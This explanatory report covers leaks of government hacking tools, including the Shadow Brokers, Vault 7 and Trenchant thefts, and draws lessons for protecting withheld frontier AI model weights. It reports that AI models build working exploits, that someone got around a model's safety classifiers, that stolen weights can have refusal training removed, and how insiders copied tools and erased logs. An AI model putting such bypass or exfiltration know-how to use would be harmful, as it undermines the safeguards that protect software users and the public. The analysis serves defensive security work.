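# Lessons from leaked state hacking tools for securing withheld frontier models

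## State hacking tools and withheld models

A state hacking tool is software that a government builds, or pays a contractor to build, to break into computers, and that it intends to keep secret. Intelligence agencies use these tools to read adversaries' messages, track suspects and occasionally sabotage machinery. Since 2016, several collections have leaked from the agencies and firms that made them, and criminals and rival states have used them against hospitals, companies and phone owners who had nothing to do with espionage.

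AI developers now hold models with some of the same uses as state hacking tools. The strongest models can find weaknesses in software and write the code to attack them, sometimes in hours where a human specialist would need weeks, so developers keep some models from general release. A model is a set of files, and anyone who copied them and had the hardware could run it without the developer's permission or safeguards.

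### Flaws, exploits and patches

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a flaw in the network file-sharing code of FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs many servers. When another computer asks to connect, the server copies part of the request into a reserved 128-byte stretch of memory, starting 32 bytes in, which leaves room for 96 bytes. The code checks the length of what it copies but wrongly allows up to about 400 bytes. An oversized request can therefore overwrite as many as 304 bytes past the end of the reserved memory, including the processor's record of which instruction to carry out next.

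An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. The exploit for this flaw consists of six requests. The attack takes more than 1,000 bytes, but only 200 fit into a single request, so the first five requests place data in the server's memory piece by piece. The sixth makes the server add the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. The attacker can then log in normally and control the whole machine.

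The mistake remained in FreeBSD for 17 years. A software maker cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. Security people call such a flaw, or an exploit for it, a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to prepare. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, an update that removes the flaw, in this case by correcting the length check. The patch disables the exploit only on the machines that install it. An attacker can also compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then target owners who are slow to update. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to these "N-days", flaws that have a patch many machines still lack.

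### Why agencies keep flaws secret, and who builds the tools

An agency that discovers a zero-day can report it or keep it secret. If the agency reports the flaw, the maker issues a patch and everyone who runs the software is safer, including the agency's own government, but the agency loses its access to its targets' computers. If it says nothing, it keeps that access but leaves its own country's banks and hospitals open to anyone else who finds the same flaw. The United States makes this choice through the vulnerabilities equities process, under a charter that the White House published in 2017. A board of officials from intelligence, law-enforcement and civilian departments weighs each flaw's value for spying or policing against the danger to the public. The charter favours disclosure, but the board may keep a flaw secret if it reviews the decision every year.

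The best-known builder of such tools is the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic espionage. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described the unit's software and called the group behind it the Equation Group, without naming the NSA. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also has a hacking division. Private contractors sell exploits and finished tools to agencies like these and to allied governments, and some firms sell to a much wider range of states. Secrets have leaked from both agencies and from a contractor. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools, WikiLeaks published CIA documents, and a manager at a US contractor sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker.

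### What it means to hold a model's weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous collection of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs the program on vast amounts of text and code, adjusting the weights a little each time so that the output improves. Whatever the model can do afterwards, from translating French to finding the flaw in FreeBSD, depends on the weights.

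Customers almost never have access to the weights of a leading model. They send text through an online interface to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receive text back. This leaves the developer with a good deal of control. For example, when the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it placed classifiers around the model. These are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, and when they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can investigate attacks spread over many requests.

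It can also switch the model off. Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, apparently because someone had shown officials a way around the safeguards. Anthropic disabled the model for every customer because it had no other way to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The model was back by 1 July with an additional classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

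The developer's classifiers, logs and account bans don't apply when a thief runs a stolen copy of the model on their own machines. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a stolen copy retains that training, but someone who has the weights can remove much of it by training the model further.

A withheld model is one that a developer keeps for its own staff or opens only to approved users. Approved users normally reach the model through an interface and don't receive its files.

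### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous. Mythos Preview produced the FreeBSD exploit several hours after a researcher asked it for flaws and exploits, with no further human help. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, write that nobody had trained it specifically for this and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

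Their most informative figures compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. When asked to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched the flaws, and the exploits ran against the code engine alone, so they could not have been used as they were to break into a user's computer. A second test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from one to five, where five means full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached grade three once, while Mythos Preview reached grade five on ten programs, all of them fully patched.

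A thousand runs of the model against OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. From a list of 100 published Linux flaws, the model picked out 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. Anthropic engineers without security training asked for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company was most worried about this last stage, joining separate weaknesses into a complete attack, more than about finding flaws.

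The model could not exploit every flaw it found. In several thousand scans of Linux, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the system's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. It also found a way for a program inside a virtual machine to write into the host computer's memory, which matters a great deal to cloud companies, but could not turn this into a working exploit.

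Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that others could later confirm what it had at the time. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only the successes. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but the company had not disclosed how often the model raised false alarms before any filtering. They added that the security firm Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models.

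The point about false alarms was fair, and later results have only partly addressed it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and called it a "step up" from its rivals. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that organisations with access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. A count of real flaws doesn't show the false-alarm rate, but it makes it hard to argue that the April examples were a lucky selection.

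Those organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic let selected defenders use the model before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, for a total of about 50. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries and required each to meet its security standards first. Participants used the model only through an interface, on Anthropic's own service or those of three cloud companies, but at least one unauthorised group still gained access through a vendor.

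Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In April, Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* had relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic.

### Which models developers withhold in December 2026

Anthropic has since put much of what it withheld in April on general sale. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient. The current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, though many questions about hacking and biology go to weaker models. Mythos 5.2 has fewer such restrictions and is for security teams and life scientists whose organisations have passed vetting.

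Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two names refer to one model with different safeguards. A thief who wanted Mythos would therefore not have to find a separate, better guarded set of weights, because the weights behind the public product, Fable, would do just as well. Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions a version on Google's cloud that Google manages, so copies of the weights presumably sit on machines that Anthropic does not run.

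OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model would at first go to a small number of approved customers because it might be misused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's test results. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and produced working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model with the same equipment. It also found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical", the top grade in its scheme for dangerous capabilities.

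Both companies also have models that no customer can use, and these are far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. She reports that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely, and that staff are arguing over whether to keep future ones inside the companies permanently. Her sources are anonymous, but the companies have shown some of the models' work in public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

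Keeping such a model internal would prevent customers from misusing it, but its weights would still be on machines that staff use every day, and they would be worth more to a thief than the weights of any model the company sells. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work.

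The NSA and the CIA had decades of experience keeping secrets when their hacking tools leaked. They investigate people before hiring them, keep sensitive work on closed networks and can rely on prosecutors to pursue leakers. Anthropic and OpenAI are young companies that built their business selling a service over the internet, and they now have secrets that the foreign intelligence services targeting those agencies would also like to have. What do the agencies' leaks imply for companies that hold model weights?

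## Court records and internal inquiries: how the tools got out

Neither the NSA nor the CIA has published a full account of how it lost its tools. The best public evidence comes from criminal cases against four people who worked for the agencies or contractors, and from an internal CIA inquiry that a US senator released with large parts blacked out. All four were insiders whose jobs gave them legitimate access to what they took.

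Court records in these cases are fairly reliable on dates, routes and payments, because a defendant who pleads guilty signs a statement of what he did, and at a trial the defence can challenge the evidence in front of a jury. But prosecutors only have to prove a crime, not explain why the employer's security let it happen, and they try to keep the stolen secrets out of open court. The CIA's investigators were looking for the agency's own mistakes, so their findings supply much of this missing information for one of the thefts.

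### The Shadow Brokers

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they posted a batch of NSA tools for breaking into firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. They tried to auction a second, encrypted batch but attracted very little money. More releases followed, and in April 2017 the group gave away the password to the encrypted batch and then published exploits for Windows. Within weeks, criminals and foreign states were using the Windows exploits in attacks.

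Nobody has publicly established where the group got the files. An employee or contractor could have carried them out, or a foreign service could have broken into an NSA network. Hackers often attack through other people's computers to hide their location, so an NSA operator could also have left the tools on a machine outside the agency, where somebody found them. Each explanation implies a different failure. A ban on portable drives might have stopped an employee, but it would have done nothing about files on a remote machine. Although this leak did more visible harm than any of the others, it offers almost no guidance on which control failed.

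The date of the theft is just as uncertain. The newest files in the first batch are dated 2013. If those dates are genuine, someone may have held the tools for almost three years before the public heard of them.

### Harold Martin and Nghia Pho

US prosecutors convicted two men who took NSA material home during these years. They charged neither with supplying the Shadow Brokers, and no public evidence shows that either did. Both men were natural suspects because they had worked in the agency's hacking unit, then called Tailored Access Operations.

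Harold Martin worked as a contractor at several government agencies between December 1993 and August 2016, employed by at least seven private companies, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He took secret papers and computer files from the late 1990s until the end of August 2016 and kept them in his house and car. CyberScoop puts the total at up to 50 terabytes. Some of it was Top Secret material that the government had also compartmented, which means that even people with a high clearance could see it only if their work on a particular programme required it. Compartmentation did not keep this material from Martin because his work gave him access to it.

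Martin pleaded guilty in March 2019 to one of the 20 counts he had faced, all of which were for keeping national defence information rather than passing it on. In July the judge sentenced him to nine years. The judge acknowledged no evidence that Martin had meant to pass anything on, DW reported. "Your worst enemy, after the usual suspects, is some of our own," Martin told the court, according to Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (2019).

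Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, joined Tailored Access Operations as a developer in April 2006 and worked on highly classified projects. From 2010 to March 2015 he took home Top Secret paper and digital material and kept it in several places in his Maryland house. The Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* notes that he had been trained to handle secrets and had signed many non-disclosure agreements. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison.

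A copy in a private house counts as a loss because the agency cannot prove that no outsider has seen it. In Martin's case, prosecutors told the court that the government often has to treat such material as compromised and then change or abandon national security programmes. After Pho's sentencing, US Attorney Robert Hur said that the NSA had been forced to give up important initiatives at great economic and operational cost. He did not say which ones, so outsiders cannot check the extent of the damage.

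The Justice Department did not explain who noticed either man or how. Both held high clearances and knew the rules. Clearances, training and signed promises depend on the person's cooperation and cannot physically stop someone from walking out with a folder or a drive. Whatever exit checks the agencies ran missed Pho for about five years and Martin for close to twenty. Martin's many changes of employer may have kept any single security office from seeing the pattern, although nobody has shown that this is why he went undetected for so long.

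### The theft from the CIA

Far more is public about the CIA's loss because the case went to trial and the agency investigated itself. Joshua Schulte worked as a developer in the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA's hacking division, from 2012 to 2016. For a time he also helped administer a server on which the division built its tools. An administrator can usually open any file on a server and control who else can open it.

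According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, managers moved Schulte to a different branch in March 2016 after disputes between him and another developer, and took him off one of his projects. In April he used his administrator powers to restore his own control of the project. When the division noticed, its leaders warned him and ordered the immediate transfer of all the developers' administrator rights, including Schulte's, to another division.

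This was a sensible response, but before Schulte lost his rights he had secretly opened an administrator session, a login that stays active, on one of the servers. Removing someone's rights does not always end the sessions they already have open. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used the session to restore his rights, broke into the backups and copied the division's entire archive of tool development. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files that recorded what people had done on the machines.

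Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, using software that hides a user's identity and location, and on 5 May he wiped the computer's drives. Ten months later, on 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began to publish the material, most of it under the name Vault 7. The CIA learned of the theft from that first disclosure. By November WikiLeaks had made 26 disclosures.

FBI agents interviewed Schulte several times that month, and he lied to them repeatedly. Later, in jail, he used smuggled phones to send a reporter more classified information. His first trial, in 2020, ended in convictions for contempt of court and false statements, and his second, in July 2022, ended in convictions for the theft and the leak. The third, in September 2023, concerned images of child sexual abuse that agents had found on his computer. In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years for all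 of these crimes, not just the leak.

### What the CIA's investigators found

A CIA task force finished its inquiry on 17 October 2017. Its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called day-to-day security in the agency's hacking division "woefully lax". Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a redacted version in June 2020, and Roll Call (2020) reported the main findings.

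The stolen tools were on DevLAN, a separate network that the division used for writing software. Its users shared administrator passwords, so a log entry might show that an administrator had done something but not which one. No effective control stopped people from copying files to a portable drive. The division had not compartmented most of its sensitive tools, so someone who got into the network could reach many projects besides their own. Old material stayed available indefinitely, so a thief could take years of work in one evening. Nobody monitored what DevLAN's users did, and there was no robust record of activity on its servers.

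Compartmentation alone might not have stopped Schulte, because he used an administrator's rights to take the archive from backups that held all the projects. He could also delete the evidence on the servers he had broken into. Monitoring would have been harder to defeat if the records had gone to a machine he did not control.

The CIA had certified and accredited DevLAN, and the task force agreed that the network met all the agency's requirements at the time. Those requirements were weaker than the ones for the CIA's ordinary office computers, which did have activity monitoring. For years, units with special missions had built and run their own systems outside the central IT department to get speed and particular functions, and they largely decided for themselves how strictly to police those systems. No single officer had the power to make sure that every system was secure, so nobody was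 accountable when one was not. The investigators thought the division had put building cyber weapons ahead of protecting its own systems. It also had no measures ready to limit the damage if the tools leaked.

The internal inquiry also found gaps in how the CIA monitored its own people. Line managers and the personnel, medical, security and counterintelligence offices did not always share what they knew about an employee. The agency frequently reviewed people with special privileges on its office network, but not those with the same privileges on networks such as DevLAN. In the weeks before the theft, Schulte's managers knew that he had quarrelled with a colleague, changed branches and abused his administrator rights. A joint review might have prompted someone to check what access he still had, although the inquiry does not establish that it would have.

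DevLAN's records were so poor that the CIA could not say how much it had lost. The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, equivalent to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages in Word. The investigators believed that WikiLeaks had everything from Stash, the part of DevLAN where developers stored source code, and Confluence, the part where they shared notes and documents. They judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a folder called Gold, which contained the finished versions of all the tools.

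Gold was better protected than the rest of the network, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to export, which may also be true of model weights. The investigators also noted that WikiLeaks had been publishing from Stash, even though Gold held newer versions that were easier to use. This argument is weak, because WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of what it had and could have been holding the finished tools back. The agency's judgement that Gold was safe deserves more caution than its criticism of itself, because it had good reason to hope Gold was safe and no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failings.

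The CIA investigators' most worrying finding was that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the special-purpose networks outside central control. The CIA could therefore have missed similar thefts, and it had no good way to find out.

The investigators wanted the agency to treat exploits and hacking tools as an exceptional risk, with stricter rules than those for other secrets. They recommended separating the tools, the knowledge of how they worked and the people who handled them, using different infrastructure where necessary, and enforcing strict need-to-know access.

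How much harm the leak did is still disputed. The Justice Department said that it cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and immediately damaged its ability to collect foreign intelligence, and a former senior CIA official called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" at the trial. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) described the leaks as largely inconsequential because most of them were manuals for old tools. The task force's inventory partly supports Axios, since WikiLeaks released guides and only limited source code in the first seven months. But a manual can help a target recognise a tool on its computers, and the CIA had to assume that WikiLeaks might hold far more than it had published. A leak can therefore be very expensive for the agency even if it is of little use to criminals. Fortune (2024) reported that Judge Furman said at the sentencing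 that "we will likely never know the full extent of the damage," though he had no doubt that it was massive.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

L3Harris Trenchant finds flaws in phones, browsers and other software and sells exploits to the US government and close allies. The American defence company L3Harris formed Trenchant in 2018 from two Australian firms, one of which had built the tool the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of a terrorist in San Bernardino, California. Peter Williams worked for Australia's electronic intelligence agency before joining one of the two firms in or before 2016. He had been stealing from the company for two and a half years when he became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

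Williams's thefts ran from April 2022 to August 2025 and covered at least eight exploit components, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet, which protected it from remote hackers but not from Williams, who worked in the building. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that he admitted copying code from the network to a portable hard drive, in Washington and in Sydney, and moving it to a personal computer. There he removed anything that pointed to him or the company before sending the files to the buyer.

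The buyer was Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. Williams emailed it in April 2022 from an anonymous account, under the name John Taylor. He signed a separate contract for each tool, the first for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. In September 2023 Operation Zero advertised payments of $200,000 to $20 million for certain phone exploits, and that December Williams signed a contract for $2 million. The court papers describe that price as consistent with the advertisement, though prosecutors have never said whether any of his tools were for phones.

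Operation Zero paid part of the price after confirming that an exploit worked, and promised more if it kept working. If the software's maker issued a patch, Williams could earn extra by supplying a version that got around it. In one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The broker was therefore buying maintenance as well as code from someone who knew the tools well and could see what Trenchant was doing with them, though it is not clear that the broker knew who he was. The contracts promised about $4 million in total, and Williams received $1.3 million before the FBI caught him.

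A routine check on debts might not have picked him out. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million during the years he was stealing from it, including more than $775,000 in 2024, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. His family and his lawyer told the court about depression, burnout and money worries. Prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury and pointed to about $1.3 million of spending on cars, jewellery, holidays and a deposit on a house. Either account might have given a colleague some reason for concern, but his pay was high enough to make much of that spending look normal.

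### The company's own inquiry

In October 2024, the month Williams was promoted, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling a component of one of its products. It opened an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of overseeing the investigator.

The investigator concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly gone online from an air-gapped device. In November, Trenchant gave this finding to the FBI, which was already running its own investigation.

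In February 2025 Trenchant summoned one of its developers to its London office, supposedly for a team-building exercise. Williams told him over video that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. Trenchant later dismissed him. Colleagues told him that the company actually suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied this, saying that he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for what Williams had done, but they did not establish that Williams had set out to frame him.

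Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) recounts from the court papers that Williams at some point recognised that a broker in South Korea had code he had written and sold. This was a sign that Operation Zero was passing his tools on, but he still sold it at least one more. In June 2025, knowing that the FBI was investigating, he signed a $500,000 contract and sent the last of the eight tools, a few days before he was due to meet the agents.

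On 2 July the agents asked him how somebody could have taken code from the network without setting off an alarm. He replied that a person with access could copy it to a phone or an external drive, which was what he had done. Zero Day reports that he also had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity, logs and data on the network. At a second interview, on 6 August, the agents confronted him with the contracts, the payment receipts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

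Trenchant had more protection than the CIA had given DevLAN. Its network was isolated, and Williams's exchange with the FBI implies that it also had some means of detecting theft. But Williams, the thief, was the person best placed to read the logs, and the investigator reported to him. An inquiry run without him, by people outside his chain of command, might still have missed the portable drive. It would at least have kept him from seeing what the company suspected while he still had a tool left to sell.

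### What the sentence and the sanctions add

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and in February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He had sold tools to a supplier of the Russian government, yet he received a shorter term than Martin, who had apparently never meant to give his hoard to anyone. The charges account for at least part of the difference, because Martin had kept classified government documents. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were "commercial products" the company could sell without the government's permission, and that nobody had shown Williams knew or intended that they would go to Moscow. Williams said he had chosen the tools least likely to do harm.

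US officials put the company's loss at $35 million, and the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quotes a prosecutor who said it was even higher. The $35 million figure came from Williams, who told the FBI while still posing as a helpful witness that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of $1.3 million he already owed, Zero Day reported. The companies submitted their evidence of the damage under seal, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the actual loss. Even $10 million is several times what Operation Zero had paid him.

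On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. He had set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to avoid earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the Treasury said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", but the Treasury did not name the user. The sanctions list also included one of Zelenyuk's associates, a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has extorted money from American hospitals. This connection suggests one way such tools could reach criminals, but it is not evidence that Williams's tools reached them that way.

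The public record does not identify the tools. Prosecutors called them Items 1 to 8, and the judge closed part of the sentencing hearing so that Trenchant and the intelligence agencies could discuss the harm. At the time of the plea, a prosecutor said the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", but gave no example. Reporters have since linked Trenchant to Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones, but they relied on other evidence. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison* notes that prosecutors have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of any wrongdoing.

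### Thefts nobody found and secrets that held

| Case | Route | Time to detection | Failed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers (NSA tools, published August 2016 to April 2017) | Unknown | Unknown; possibly about three years before publication | Unknown |
| Harold Martin (several agencies, including the NSA) | Carried papers and files to his home and car | Up to about 20 years | Checks on what leaves the building |
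| Nghia Pho (NSA) | Carried papers and files home | Up to about 5 years | Checks on what leaves the building |
| Joshua Schulte (CIA) | Used an open administrator session to copy backups, then sent them to WikiLeaks from home | 10½ months, until WikiLeaks published | Ending old sessions, activity monitoring, protection of backups, portable drives |
| Peter Williams (Trenchant) | Copied code from an air-gapped network to a portable drive, then sent it to a broker | 30 months until the FBI's warning, 40 until he confessed | Portable drives, oversight of senior staff, independence of the inquiry |

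For Martin and Pho, the times in the table are measured to the end of the thefts, because the Justice Department did not say when anyone first became suspicious. In the two cases where the moment of discovery is public, the employers learned of the thefts from outsiders. WikiLeaks published the CIA's files, and the FBI told Trenchant that a broker had its code. Both employers might have remained unaware if the people who received the tools had been more discreet.

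The known cases are a poor sample of all thefts, because a foreign intelligence service that copied a set of tools and used them sparingly would leave no publication, reseller or defendant. The fact that all four defendants were insiders doesn't mean that outsiders rarely succeed. American prosecutors can arrest a contractor in Maryland but seldom an intelligence officer in Moscow or Beijing, and an agency that discovers a break-in by a foreign service has good reasons not to announce it.

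The records also leave out successes. Many people must have had access comparable to Martin's or Williams's and stolen nothing, and the agencies have presumably kept many tools secret until patches made them useless. The agencies publish no figures on either, so nobody can calculate how likely a tool is to leak in a given year, or how many thefts a ban on portable drives has prevented. The Gold folder is the only evidence in these cases that stronger protection may have worked, and the CIA's investigators had only moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder.

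## Code comparisons and network scans: how the NSA tools spread

A thief may leave a copy of a stolen tool on the computers they attack, even if the theft never reaches a court. Security companies collect malicious programs from their customers' machines and keep them for years. After the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, researchers compared the originals with programs that Chinese groups had used earlier and found a match in two cases. Other researchers scanned the internet in the days after publication to count the machines infected with one of the tools.

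### Buckeye's copy

Buckeye, also known as APT3, is a Chinese hacking group that began spying in 2009 or earlier, mainly on organisations in the United States. *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019) cites earlier research linking the group to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

*Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, dates the Buckeye group's first known use of NSA software to 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. That day the group attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. It used a program called Bemstour to break into Windows computers and install a version of DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the NSA's collection. A backdoor keeps a compromised machine open to the attacker, who can then load and run more software on it. DoublePulsar became public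 in April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers released it.

Bemstour relied on two flaws that Microsoft did not know about in 2016. Microsoft patched one in March 2017 and the other in March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it. Buckeye seemed to become inactive in mid-2017, but somebody kept using Bemstour until at least September 2018. The newest sample Symantec saw dates from 23 March 2019, eleven days after the second patch. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye was still active or had passed Bemstour on to another group.

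Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar could handle newer editions of Windows than the one the Shadow Brokers released, and it had an extra layer of scrambling that made the code harder to recognise. Symantec thought the NSA's own developers might have added the scrambling, in which case Buckeye had a later version than the Shadow Brokers did. Lechtik and Grossman, of the security company Check Point, concluded that Buckeye had reused the NSA's code largely unchanged and wrapped it in code of its own to hide that it was using an American tool.

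Symantec reported that it "remains unknown" how Buckeye got the tools, but suggested that the group could have rebuilt them from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. Lechtik and Grossman found evidence for this in Bemstour. Some numbers in the messages that Windows computers exchange normally differ from one connection to the next, but Bemstour's developers had written fixed values into the program, many of them close together, as if copied from a recording. The program also contained scraps of other messages and what looked like the name of a computer and its user, none of which it needed.

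Buckeye probably had only a few of the NSA's tools. The NSA had an exploit called EternalRomance, which worked mostly on Windows 7 and older versions, and another called EternalSynergy, which extended the same attack to Windows 8. Buckeye had an equivalent of EternalRomance but had to find a flaw of its own to attack newer versions, so it probably did not have EternalSynergy. Symantec adds that the group never used FuzzBunch, the program NSA operators used to manage these tools.

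Lechtik and Grossman think the source was most likely a computer in China that the NSA attacked while Buckeye was watching, though it could have been a machine elsewhere that Buckeye had already broken into. Buckeye would then have got a powerful exploit for a fraction of its development cost. The copy was simpler than the original in some respects, because Buckeye used a different flaw that revealed more useful information about the target's memory, but the copy was also slightly more likely to crash the machine.

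The evidence that Buckeye got the tools by recording an NSA attack is good but circumstantial. Symantec's press release, *Buckeye attack group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers leak*, went further than the company's full report by presenting the case as the first Symantec had seen of a group recovering unknown tools from attacks against it. The full report is a better guide because it calls a poorly secured NSA server and a rogue insider less likely explanations without ruling them out.

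### Jian

In the second case, researchers had both the original exploit and the copy. Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, caught an exploit for an unknown Windows flaw and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to another Chinese group, APT31. The exploit gave full control of a computer to an attacker who was already running a program on it, but it could not break in from outside.

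Four years later, Itkin and Cohen (2021) examined this exploit, which they call Jian, in *The Story of Jian*. It collected far more detail about the target's version of Windows than it needed, which was unusual for the Chinese exploits they knew. It also contained a distinctive table of settings for different versions. They searched for other programs with the same table and found two files from the Shadow Brokers' release. One, an NSA exploit code-named EpMe, used the same flaw as Jian.

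Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for similarities that the shared flaw could not explain. Both programs opened a window named "h", used print job number 5, and gave a document the same name, two characters that together mean nothing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The researchers' own reconstruction of the NSA exploit still worked when they changed such values. Both programs also laid out a set of fake objects in memory the same way, although other layouts would have worked. Independent developers would be very unlikely to make all the same choices. Itkin and Cohen found no trace of a third program that both could have copied, though this remains possible in theory.

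The researchers then had to work out who had copied whom. NSA exploits had used the window name "h" since 2008. Jian contained instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. Those instructions had a purpose in the NSA's software, because EpMe shared code with EpMo, the second file from the search, which did work on Windows 2000. Jian's developers had also started to renumber a list of Windows updates to suit their own habits but stopped halfway, which introduced an error. A message they left in the code wrongly calls the flaw an "overflow". All of this is what one would expect from programmers adapting code they did not fully understand.

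EpMe dates from 2013 at the latest. Jian's core is dated October 2014 and the complete tool May 2015, so APT31 apparently had the exploit for more than two years before Microsoft's patch. Build software writes these dates into a program, and a developer can change them. They also show only when APT31 built the tool, not when it first used it in an attack. The evidence for an American target is even weaker, because it rests on Lockheed Martin having reported the exploit.

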